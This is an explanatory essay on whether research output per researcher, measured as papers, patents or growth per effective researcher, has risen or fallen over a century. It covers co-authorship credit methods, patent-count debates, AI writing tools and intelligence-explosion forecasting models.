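# Long-run trends in research output per researcher, and whether cognitive productivity has risen

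## What output per researcher measures, and how it relates to cognitive ability

Output per researcher is research results divided by the number of people who produced them. The results may be journal papers, patents, new drugs, bushels of wheat per acre or percentage points of economic growth. Economists and historians of science have calculated such ratios over periods as long as a century. Readers have variously concluded from them that the easy discoveries are gone, that institutions waste talent, or that scientists are less clever, or cleverer, than they used to be.

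Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, estimate that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Whether output per researcher has risen or fallen depends on the measure. Bloom and colleagues found that economic growth per unit of research effort fell steeply. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to census records covering all American private employers and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017, although the same ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market.

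### Three quantities called productivity

People disagree partly because they use "productivity" for at least three different ratios. The simplest is the number of papers or patents per person, with each counted as one regardless of importance. These counts are easy to compile and go back a long way, but they also change whenever publishing or patenting habits change.

The number of important ideas per person is closer to what most people have in mind, but it is much harder to count because someone has to judge importance. *Scientific stagnation*, a set of notes by the essayist Gwern Branwen, separates the judgement of contemporaries (citations, awards) from the judgement of posterity (the space that later reference works give to a discovery). Contemporaries can be wrong, and posterity's judgement takes decades to form. Fort and colleagues found that citations and a measure of "breakthrough"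 patents both rose per research dollar, even among the listed companies whose plain patent counts had fallen.

Growth per effective researcher measures output as growth rather than as a count of documents. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. For the economy as a whole, the numerator is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The denominator is research spending divided by the average earnings of a college graduate. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when graduates earn an average of $100,000 therefore has 100 effective researchers, regardless of its headcount or how much of the money it spends on equipment.

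Because the measure uses wages to count researchers, a less talented person hired at half the pay counts as half a researcher. Bloom and colleagues therefore argue that it already accounts for any decline in average talent as research expands. But it accounts only for differences among people employed at the same time. If every graduate became 20% abler and pay rose to match, spending and wages would rise together, the number of effective researchers would not change, and the gain would appear as higher research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite error is also possible: if expanding colleges admit weaker students, the average graduate's pay rises too slowly and the count of effective researchers comes out too high. They got similar results when they used national income per person instead of graduate pay.

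Growth also depends on more than researchers. Someone has to have an idea, and then a firm has to turn it into better or cheaper goods. Fort and colleagues argue that a fall in growth per researcher implies a fall in ideas only if the second step works equally well in every decade. They estimated the two steps separately and found that firms' patents were about as strongly associated with growth in sales per worker in later years as in earlier ones, while the growth that patents do not account for declined. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, goes further and attributes the slowdown in growth to markets becoming worse at spreading good inventions. Fort and colleagues concede that patents are only a subset of ideas, so the dispute remains open. But if they are even partly right, some of the fall in growth per researcher is unrelated to researchers.

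### Ability as one factor among several

Take any of these ratios and ask what could move it. A researcher gets more done if she is abler, has better instruments, can draw on more existing knowledge, spends more of the week on research, or works in a better-run organisation. She gets less done if the problems are harder. As a rough formula:

output per researcher = (ability × tools × knowledge × time × organisation) ÷ difficulty

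Suppose every factor equals 1 in some starting year. If ability then rises by 20%, tools become twice as good and problems become four times as hard, with the rest unchanged, the index falls to 1.2 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.6. The index also falls to 0.6 if ability drops by 40% and nothing else changes. Someone who has only the output series therefore cannot tell whether ability rose or fell.

Information about the other factors helps only if it is accurate. In the first case, suppose an analyst knows that difficulty rose fourfold but believes that tools became three times as good, when they became only twice as good. Working backwards from 0.6, he gets an ability of 0.8 and reports a 20% decline, when ability actually rose 20%. Nobody has measured a century of improvement in scientific instruments, let alone the difficulty of problems, precisely enough to rule out an error of that size.

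The multiplication is a simplification. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, in which slow tasks hold up the rest. In his model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress only in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If instruments and computers take 30% of the budget, making them 10% better yields about 3% more progress. By the same algebra, making researchers 10% more capable at unchanged wages would yield about 7% more. "Tools twice as good" in the example above therefore has to mean tools that double output, which requires much more than doubling a microscope's resolution.

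"Ability" also needs a narrow meaning, to keep it separate from the other factors. Cognitive capacity here is how well a person can solve unfamiliar problems, apart from the knowledge, tools, time and colleagues available. Knowledge is what the person has already learned, and skill is what practice has made quick and reliable. A chemist uses knowledge when she remembers that a certain reaction fails in water, and skill when she runs the standard synthesis without spoiling a batch. She relies on cognitive capacity when the synthesis fails for a reason that she has never met and that no textbook covers. The three are hard to separate in any real career. Branwen notes that researchers tend to do their best work in their late thirties or early forties, although intelligence declines steadily from the twenties, presumably because they are still gaining knowledge faster than they are losing capacity.

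Cognitive productivity is the research output attributable to cognitive capacity when problems, tools, knowledge and organisation are held fixed. No published series measures it. Intelligence tests come closer to measuring capacity, and average scores rose across generations during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but there is no natural way to convert a test score into discoveries.

### The idea production function

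Growth economists compress most of this into one equation, the idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write it in the form that Bloom and colleagues' work made familiar:

g = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, for instance total factor productivity or the number of transistors on a chip, and g is its growth rate. S is research input, either a headcount or the effective number of researchers. The constant α sets how much growth a given input produces. It also includes the effect of anything the equation omits, such as better management or more able scientists, unless the economist has already counted it in S.

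The exponent λ describes crowding, or how growth changes when more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.75, or about 1.7, if λ = 0.75. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. A second car factory makes as many cars as the first, but a second team that designs the same algorithm adds almost nothing, because everyone can use the first team's design. Some steps also have to wait for others. He points out that a factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers join it.

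There is no consensus on the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues use 1 in their main calculations, partly because weaker recruits are paid less and so already count for less in the measure of research effort, and partly because duplication should matter less when a field grows gradually. Setting λ to 0.75 shrinks the measured declines by roughly a quarter, but most of them remain. λ could exceed 1 if researchers stimulate one another.

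The other exponent, β, describes how quickly further progress becomes harder as technology advances. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can sustain. This might happen because earlier workers took the easy discoveries, or because newcomers need longer to learn what is already known; β does not distinguish between these causes. Estimating β separately from λ is hard. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gets a β of about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1, while MacAskill and Moorhouse pair a β of 2.4 with a λ of 0.75, so the ratio of β to λ is nearly the same in both (about 3 and 3.2).

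Many papers use φ (phi) in place of β. For example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the yearly gain in A on the left, where the equation above has the growth rate, and gives A the exponent φ on the right. Dividing both sides by A turns the gain into a growth rate and the exponent into φ − 1, which must equal −β, so φ = 1 − β. Charles Jones says he has gone back and forth between the two notations in his own work. The table gives the output of an unchanged group of researchers after technology has doubled.

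| φ | β | Growth rate | Absolute gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unchanged | doubles |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | falls to 71% | rises to 141% |
| 0 | 1 | falls to 50% | unchanged |
| −2 | 3 | falls to 12.5% | falls to 25% |

The last two columns can differ greatly, and careless readers confuse them. In a 2005 paper that Branwen quotes, Benjamin Jones calculated that the number of American knowledge workers rose about 19-fold over the twentieth century, while productivity grew at a steady rate and rose sixfold. In absolute terms, each worker in 2000 added roughly 30% (6/19) as much to productivity as a worker in 1900. Each worker's contribution to the growth rate fell further, to about 5% (1/19) of its 1900 level. Bloom and colleagues use the growth rate, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

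Dividing the equation by S gives research productivity as α S^(λ−1) A^(−β). It falls whenever A rises and β is above zero, even if α never changes. We should therefore expect a steep decline if researchers' ability stays constant or rises slowly while their problems get harder.

A one-time rise in researchers' ability would be hard to see in the growth data. Suppose ability rises 20%, that this is equivalent to having 20% more researchers, and that λ = 1 and β = 3. Growth runs 20% faster at first. Then, as technology gets ahead of its old path, further progress becomes harder and growth drifts back to its previous rate, leaving technology about 6% higher than it would have been (1.2 to the power of one third). At 1.5% growth a year, that is about four years of progress, spread over decades and mixed in with the effects of wars, recessions and revisions to the data. Charles Jones makes the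 same point about schooling, which raises the quality of researchers by some multiple and then stops. For quality to replace growing numbers indefinitely, human capital would have to keep growing exponentially, and he sees essentially no evidence that it can.

### More researchers or better ones

Treating ability as extra headcount is convenient but may be badly wrong. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. If only people above a certain level of ability can solve some problems, a small rise in ability at the top could be worth more than any number of recruits, and S would not reflect this.

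This point now matters in practice to people forecasting what happens when AI systems do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. To estimate how much faster progress would then be, forecasters need to know the returns to additional research labour, which depend on λ and β and are usually summarised by their ratio, r = λ/β.

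Forecasters also need to know how the effect of more capable researchers compares with that of more researchers. Software improvements can make an existing AI system cheaper to run, so that more copies can work at once, or they can produce a more capable system. Chan and colleagues' model treats gains in capability as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Trammell adds that copies of one system share its biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The historical data offer little help in deciding whether numbers can substitute for capability. The estimates of r for AI research that Chan and colleagues rely on measure labour by the number of distinct authors publishing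 in a field, so Radford and a first-year student with one paper each count equally.

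## Papers per researcher

Scientists' publication lists have grown longer. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, compared researchers at Western institutions who began publishing in the late 1990s with those who began in the early 2010s. Depending on the field, the later group had their names on 22% to 46% more papers in their first ten years. They also worked in much larger teams, and dividing the credit for each paper among its authors removed most or all of the increase.

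### How publication lists grow without more papers

Suppose N researchers write P distinct papers, with k authors on each. Every author lists the paper on their CV, so the average CV gains (P × k)/N papers, even though there are only P/N distinct papers per researcher. If teams get larger, CVs get longer even when the same people write the same number of papers.

If 100 researchers write 100 papers in a year, with two authors on each, the average researcher adds two papers to their CV. If 100 researchers later write only 90 papers in a year, with four authors on each, the average researcher adds 3.6. Papers per CV have then risen by 80%, even though the number of distinct papers per researcher has fallen by 10%.

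The gap is just as wide in real data. In a 2014 article for Elsevier's newsletter *Research Trends*, Plume and van Weijen counted the papers in Scopus, the publisher's database of journal articles and conference papers. The 2.4 million papers from 2013 listed 10 million author names, which belonged to about 4.3 million people. The average author therefore appeared on 2.31 papers that year, but dividing the number of papers by the number of authors gives only 0.56.

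### Sharing out the credit

Leibel thinks the ideal measure would be P/N, the number of papers divided by the number of researchers, but no identifier covers all researchers over several decades, so nobody knows N. The alternative is to follow a sample of individuals and use fractional counting, which gives each of them a share of every paper they wrote and adds up the shares.

Equal fractional counting gives each of n authors 1/n of a paper, so five authors get 0.2 each. That probably undervalues junior researchers, who often do most of the work and appear first in the list. Leibel therefore uses a position-weighted method called the A-index. It assumes that the shares add up to one and that each author contributed more than the next one in the list. Many divisions satisfy both conditions: two authors could split a paper 51–49 or 99–1. The A-index treats all the possible divisions as equally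 likely and gives each author the average share for his or her position. For position i in a list of n authors, this is

(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

With three authors, the first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61, the second (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.28 and the third (1/3)/3 = 0.11. The first of five authors gets 0.46, more than twice an equal share of 0.20.

In many fields the last author is the senior researcher who coordinated the work, and studies of individual contributions have found that last authors usually contribute more than those in the middle. Leibel adjusts the index so that the last author gets the second-largest share. The three shares, in author order, become 0.61, 0.11 and 0.28.

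For measuring trends, each paper's credit shares have to add up to one. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (Khan and Tozal, 2025) proposes giving the first two authors a full credit each, the third a half, the fourth a third, the fifth a fifth, and so on, following the reciprocals of the Fibonacci numbers. This limits the reward for adding a name at the end of a long list. But a paper by one person gets one credit in total and a paper by five gets about three, so a historical series that used this scheme would rise whenever teams grew.

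### Careers that began between 1900 and 1998

The longest series comes from Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*. Their main difficulty was telling apart the many scientists who share a surname and an initial, so they took only authors with at least three initials, such as "Vleminckx-SGE", from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. They kept those whose papers spanned at least 15 years and who worked in North America, Western Europe, Australia or New Zealand. This left 41,427 people with 760,323 papers. When they checked 50 names by hand, 47 had no namesakes. Any remaining confusion should make recent researchers look more productive, because namesakes become more common as the profession grows.

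Fanelli and Larivière counted the papers researchers published in the first 15 years of their career. The raw number per researcher was stable or rising in every discipline over the 20th century, and rose in most after 1980. The number of co-authors grew faster, from almost none in 1900 to an average of between two and seven by the end of the century, except in the arts and humanities. Adjusted for co-authors, output was highest in the first half of the century and then declined. Since 1980 it has been stable or falling in most disciplines, and has grown by less than 1% a year in the others.

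Their adjustment is flawed because it divides each person's total by the average number of authors per paper, instead of dividing the credit for each paper separately. Someone with one solo paper and one nine-author paper should be credited with 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11, papers, but dividing two papers by an average team of five gives only 0.4. As very large teams became more common, this method would have exaggerated the decline.

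Counting only first-authored papers avoids this problem, and that count did not grow either. Researchers who started in 1998 were first author on about two fewer papers than those who started in 1950. The count did rise in some fields after 1980, from about three to five for chemists and from four to six for earth and space scientists.

### Careers that began since 1996

Scientific publishing has expanded fastest since those careers began, so Leibel repeated the exercise for people who started publishing between 1996 and 2015, following their output through 2024. Scopus and OpenAlex, an open database, each use their own software to decide which papers belong to which person. Leibel kept only people on whom the two databases agreed, rather than relying on unusual names. Both had to give the same year of first publication, and each identity in one had to correspond to exactly one in the other.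 The two lists of papers also had to match, completely in the main analysis and by about 90% in looser versions.

He left out people who averaged more than 20 co-authors, as well as physics and mathematics, where very large collaborations and alphabetical author lists make shares hard to interpret. He also limited the study to North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, because names from some other regions are nearly impossible to tell apart in the Latin alphabet. The main sample has 90,735 people with at least ten years of publications. The table compares those who started in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

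| Field | Papers | Authors per paper | Fractional output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

Only the rise in chemistry and the fall in the life sciences are statistically significant. Where publication lists are longer, the difference is one or two papers per person over a decade.

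To test whether his own choices had produced this result, Leibel ran 16 versions of the analysis for each field. He used two databases, two ways of dividing credit among middle authors, two levels of required agreement on a person's papers (complete and 90%), and two definitions of who was still active, one stricter than the other. He divided the average trend by an error that combined sampling noise with the disagreement among versions, and called a trend robust if the ratio was above 1.96 or below −1.96. Only the life sciences had a robust trend, a fall of 0.47% per starting year with a ratio of −3.18. The growth in chemistry shrank to almost nothing. In the health sciences, OpenAlex generally showed a small rise and Scopus a small fall.

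All 16 versions, however, give the first author a large share of the credit. When a team grows from four to six people, an equal share falls by a third, but a first author's A-index share falls by only 22%. The method therefore reduces the measured effect of growing teams on junior researchers. Dividing the growth in papers by the growth in team size gives a fall of about 10% in both chemistry and the health sciences, whereas the A-index gives rises of 8% and 1%. The A-index may well describe junior researchers' work better than equal shares do, but it also makes an increase easier to find, and Leibel still found hardly any.

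### What could a flat count hide?

Both studies include only people who published for ten or fifteen years. If harsher competition had left a more select group of survivors, one would expect their output to rise, but it did not. Including shorter careers makes the trend worse. When Leibel required only five years of activity, fractional output fell in all five fields, and the decline was robust in chemistry, earth science and the life sciences. Fanelli and Larivière found a pronounced decline when they shortened their window to eight years. Neither study covers people who publish a paper or two during a doctorate and then leave.

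A more serious problem is that a paper may contain more work than it used to. Leibel cites an analysis which found that life-science articles from 2013 had more figures and much more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the average numbers of references, tables and figures grew in all five disciplines they covered. Nobody has converted these changes into hours of work or amounts of discovery, but even slow growth in content could reverse the trend. If the content of a paper grew by 1% a year, it would grow by 16% over the 15 years between Leibel's groups, and the 9% fall in the life sciences would become a rise of about 6%. However, added content, such as a table that a referee demanded, does not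 necessarily add knowledge.

Gift authorship, the practice of listing people who contributed little or nothing, could also hide a rise in output per researcher. If one of four authors did no work, the others each get credit for a quarter of the paper instead of a third. Khan and Tozal describe several varieties, including authors who pay for a place, senior staff who pressure juniors to list them, and groups who routinely add one another's names. Swapping names does not change the average, because two scientists who each write a paper and add the other's name get half the credit for two papers instead of full credit for one. Only gifts to people outside the sample, such as department heads, lower the measured output of young researchers.

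Leibel knows of no evidence that such habits have changed enough to matter. Fanelli and Larivière are less sure about authorship customs in general, because technicians, statisticians and laboratory directors who were once thanked in a footnote may now be listed as authors. That would also understate fractional output per scientist.

Trends also differ by country. In Italy, Spain, Portugal and Belgium, Fanelli and Larivière found the rate of first-authored papers had tripled since the 1980s. They think researchers in southern Europe moved from national journals, which the database did not cover, to international journals in English, which it did. Leibel suggests the same explanation for Italy and Spain in his data. In the United States, Britain, France and Germany, scientists already published mainly in English-language international journals, and fractional output did not rise in any field.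 These four countries supply over 60% of his sample.

### Counting everyone in a database

One can also measure output across a whole database by dividing the number of papers in a year by the number of authors who appear that year. Plume and van Weijen found that each year between 2003 and 2013, on average, authors per paper grew by 1.8% and the number of papers each author appeared on grew by 0.9%, while distinct papers per author fell by 0.8%. They quote nearly the same rates for 1980 to 2002. Compounded from 1980 to 2013, distinct papers per author fell by about a fifth.

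Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, did the same for 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024. The average author's yearly number of papers rose until 2020, while the average sum of fractional shares fell by about 10%. They report a much steeper fall after 2020, but recent papers are slow to enter the database, so the figures for the last few years are unreliable.

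Cunningham and colleagues suspect that gift authorship has contributed to these declines. The declines could also arise without any fall in productivity, because a yearly count includes only researchers who published that year. Suppose a group of ten researchers produces five papers a year. If each paper has a different single author, the count includes five people with one paper each. If they write the same five papers in pairs, the count includes all ten, and output per author drops to 0.5. Following the same people for ten or fifteen years avoids most of this distortion, so the cohort studies deserve more weight.

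Plume and van Weijen also say that the research workforce grew about as fast as the number of papers, at 3 to 4% a year, which would make papers per researcher roughly flat. But their own totals grew by about 6% a year.

### What this implies about ability

A flat trend in fractionally counted papers per researcher means only that ability and the other factors behind output have together kept pace with the effort a paper requires. Ability may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

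In the cohort studies, larger teams account for nearly all of the extra papers on scientists' publication lists, so the longer lists are not evidence that scientists have become abler or more hard-working. A flat series also gives little support to the claim that scientists have become less able, though the life sciences may be an exception.

Fractional output might be a poor measure of ability even with perfect data. Editors and hiring committees judge researchers against their contemporaries. If every scientist became twice as capable, editors might expect twice as much in each paper, and the number of papers per person would barely change. Rising standards of this kind would explain the growing numbers of figures and references, but cheaper software and longer online articles could explain them equally well.

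### AI writing tools and paper counts since 2023

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, have made manuscripts easier to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect on output in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They had a model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies of the two versions, and flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewritten ones. They counted authors as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract. Compared with similar non-adopters, adopters increased their output by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly social science). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, as one would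 expect if the tools mostly help people write in English.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces an increase even when nothing has changed. The month before an author's first flag has no flagged papers, and authors tend to post fewer papers in such months, so later months look productive by comparison. If each paper has a 15% chance of a flag, and output varies randomly around a constant average, the method produces an apparent rise of about 18%. Renault and colleagues also reran the analysis with flags unrelated to AI. Random flags gave an average rise of about 35%, and flags for the words "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, compared with 43% in their reconstruction of the original result.

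In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the problem is real but argued that its size depends on how many papers get flagged. They flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, and found that adopters' output rose 13% more than the random flags could explain, or 20% more with a stricter detector. Researchers who adopted LLMs in 2023 posted 17 to 25% more papers a month in early 2024 than in early 2022, though that comparison has no control group. A more conservative design, which includes future adopters in the comparison group, gives an estimate of about 7%.

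An association of roughly 7 to 25% therefore remains for models available up to mid-2024. The tools may not be the cause. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports, based on 1.1 million papers, that AI-modified text is more common among first authors who post preprints more often, and people who already write a lot may have more use for a writing tool. The estimates also count each preprint in full for every author, so they may still partly reflect growth in collaboration.

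Bekkerman and colleagues found that the total number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics. Health and life science papers also jumped in 2023, but they attribute this to recovery from the pandemic. Average team size mostly stayed on its earlier trend, except in computer science in Asia, where it grew faster.

More papers need not mean proportionally more good ones. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among preprints without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue. Among AI-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published, so polished prose no longer helps editors pick out careful work.

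By 2026 the increase in some fields was obvious without a statistical test. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. It reports 1,665 for 2027, when the organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to generate papers that make progress on important problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. They responded by limiting each author to five submissions and requiring a video in which an author explains the work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never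 published at a major conference in the field.

These totals count submissions, not publications, and do not separate growth due to new authors from growth due to existing authors submitting more. AI use also creates a new problem for fractional counting. STOC permits substantial use of AI if authors disclose it, but accepts only humans as authors. The shares of each paper therefore still add up to one paper credited to humans, however much of the work AI did.

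## Patents per researcher

Patents avoid one weakness of paper counts because an applicant has to pay for each one and an examiner has to agree that the invention is new. But firms decide what to patent for commercial reasons, which have changed a great deal over a century.

### What a patent records

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or using a new device or process for a fixed number of years. In return, the owner publishes a description of how it works. The standard for granting a patent is not very high. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, a survey of research based on patent counts, Griliches (1990) reports that about two in three American applications succeeded in the 1970s. The rate was over 90% in France and about 35% in Germany, so equally inventive countries could have very different numbers of patents.

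A firm applies when the likely value of the exclusive right, after subtracting the harm from telling competitors about the invention, exceeds the cost of applying. Friendlier courts, cheaper lawyers or a greater risk of imitation can therefore all increase patenting. It helps to split the ratio in two:

patents per researcher = inventions per researcher × patents per invention

Suppose 100 researchers make 50 inventions a year and their employer patents 30 of them. If the employer decides that secrecy is safer and patents only 15, the number of patents per researcher falls from 0.30 to 0.15, although the researchers are as inventive as before. The ratio can also rise if lawyers split one invention into several patents.

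Most patents are worth little. In a 1957 survey that Griliches describes, American owners reported an average gain of about $112,000 per patent, but the median was close to zero. European data on patent renewal fees suggest that 5 to 10% of patents hold half the total value. A firm can therefore stop filing its weakest applications and lose very little. Griliches estimates that the number of patents a firm files in a year explains only about 7% of the variation in their total value.

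### The long fall in patents per unit of research

People have worried about American patent counts since at least the 1930s. In 1935 the sociologist Robert Merton noted that patents had barely kept pace with population since 1885, and suspected that technical progress was slowing. That year S. C. Gilfillan, a writer on invention, blamed the decline in patenting on falling innate ability, which he attributed to immigration and to higher birth rates among the less intelligent.

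Patent applications by American residents peaked in the late 1920s, fell during the Depression and World War II, and then stayed roughly flat until the late 1980s. From 1954 to 1987, companies' research spending grew by about 5% a year after inflation, a fivefold increase overall, so applications per research dollar fell by roughly four-fifths.

The drop in granted patents during the 1970s caused particular alarm, but Griliches found that the number of grants followed the number of patent examiners almost one for one, while applications barely changed. In 1979 grants fell sharply because the Patent Office had no money to print the patents it had approved.

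He thought the longer decline came mainly from a "shrinking yardstick", meaning that a given amount of invention produced fewer patents. Courts had become more hostile to patent holders in the late 1930s, applications took longer, and many companies found they could rely on secrecy or being first to market. Rising wages also made the paperwork more expensive, so firms had less reason to patent minor inventions. A shift towards industries that patent little explained almost none of the fall.

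The best evidence for his view came from Europe. Patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain, France and Germany between 1965 and 1975. But when Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes used renewal decisions to estimate what the patents were worth, they found that the total value of patents per scientist was stable in Britain and Germany and slightly lower in France. Later work on American manufacturers also supports his view. Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Research Productivity and Patent Quality Measurement with Multiple Indicators*, found that between 1980 and 1993 firms with better patents had fewer of them per research dollar.

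Griliches also considered whether official price indexes understated how fast the cost of research was rising. If the true cost rose 3 to 4% a year faster than the indexes showed, most of the fall in patents per dollar would disappear. But he acknowledged that this is hard to distinguish from good ideas running out, since research may cost more because the remaining problems are harder.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) lists three possible causes of the decline: inventions have become harder to find, larger markets make it worth spending more on each one, or firms patent a smaller share of them. Kortum had earlier concluded that the third must have contributed. But surveys of research managers did not show firms becoming less inclined to patent, so he built a model to see whether the first two could explain the decline on their own.

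In the model, researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed pool, and an idea is patented only if it is better than all earlier ideas for the same product. The next idea has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far after 99 draws, and a 1 in 1,000 chance after 999. Keeping the number of patents steady therefore takes more and more researchers. Productivity can still grow at a constant rate, because each patent improves on the previous best by a constant percentage on average. Firms keep paying for the extra research because a given percentage improvement is worth more in a larger economy.

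In Kortum's model, patents per researcher fall even though researchers never become less able, so Gilfillan's conclusion about native ability does not follow from the patent data.

### The rise after the mid-1980s

According to a 1998 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), American inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 patent applications a year from 1900 to 1980. The number then rose to record highs of about 120,000 a year between 1985 and 1995, too quickly for a change in native ability to explain the increase.

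Many observers attributed the rise in American patenting to a specialised appeals court, created by Congress in 1982, that strengthened the position of patent holders. Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, tested this explanation with American and international data, because stronger American patent protection should attract foreign applicants as well as domestic ones. They concluded that the evidence did not support the court as the cause, and that better management of research had led to more innovation.

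In *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, Lerner examined 177 changes in patent policy across sixty countries. Strengthening protection seemed to do little to increase applications by a country's own inventors. Other economists disagree about the American case. In a review of the dispute, Gallini cites several who accept that the US reforms increased patenting but argue that the extra patents may be wasteful, undeserved or an obstacle to later inventors.

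The law also changed in ways largely unrelated to the new court. Arora and colleagues (2008) note that patents came to cover software, life forms and business methods, that patent holders won more of their lawsuits, and that managers paid more attention to patents. A company that became able to patent its software would have more patents per programmer even if it invented nothing more. If Kortum and Lerner are right, however, researchers did become more productive, but because of how research was organised rather than because of their ability.

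### Patents and research spending at all American firms

Most early studies covered manufacturers or publicly listed companies. Fort and colleagues built a panel of nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021 and matched it to patents with at least one American owner. They dated each patent by its application and left out applications made after 2016, because these might still be waiting for a decision. The panel includes 85 to 89% of these patents, compared with 54 to 63% for listed companies. Broad coverage has become more important over time, since manufacturers' share of patents fell from 78% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

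The researchers measure research input mainly by the spending that firms report in government surveys, adjusted for consumer prices, rather than by counting individual scientists. The surveys miss many firms, so the researchers also use payroll at research laboratories, payroll at all professional, technical and management sites, and total payroll. Adjusting for consumer prices makes a rise in patents per unit of input harder to find. Bloom and colleagues instead divide spending by graduates' wages, which gives a smaller increase in research input if wages grow faster than prices.

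Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed companies, the ratio followed the same path for a decade and then fell below its starting point.

Part of the overall rise may come from changes in which firms the surveys cover. Until 1992 they covered only manufacturers known to do research, and then they expanded to many other firms. Griliches found that small firms get more patents per reported research dollar, partly because they do a lot of unreported informal research. Adding such firms would raise the ratio even if no firm had become more inventive.

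Fort and colleagues therefore also compared each firm with itself over time. They estimated the elasticity of patents to research input, roughly the percentage change in a firm's patents that accompanies a 1% change in its input. They measured research input as accumulated past spending or payroll, depreciated by 15% a year. The table gives the estimates for 1977–81 and for the last available period (2012–16 for patents and 2007–11 for the two quality measures).

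| Research input | Patents | Citations by other firms | Breakthrough patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.26 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.43 | 0.16 → 0.38 |
| Professional, technical and management payroll | 0.26 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.33 |
| Research laboratory payroll | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| Total payroll | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.76 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 0.48 rather than 0.51 for the final estimate in the first row. Many of the changes for citations and breakthroughs are not statistically significant.

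Every elasticity is below 1, so a firm that expands its research gets fewer patents per dollar. Doubling research spending goes with 20% more patents at an elasticity of 0.26 and 42% more at 0.51, so the drop in patents per dollar has become smaller over time. These estimates are not causal, since a firm with promising ideas may both spend more and patent more. Griliches also warned that much research spending pays for development work that yields no patents, which lowers the estimates. If the share of spending on such work fell over time, the elasticity would rise even if research itself had not changed.

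Fort and colleagues also tested whether the average firm patents less than it used to, given its research input. They found a statistically significant long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but both of those use plain patent counts, one with research spending as the input and the other with total payroll. They concede that patents grew much more slowly than research spending alone would have predicted, which somewhat supports the idea that patents have become harder to obtain.

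Patent quality was measured by citations from other firms in a patent's first five years, and by the number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar rose until the last decade and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the personal-computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

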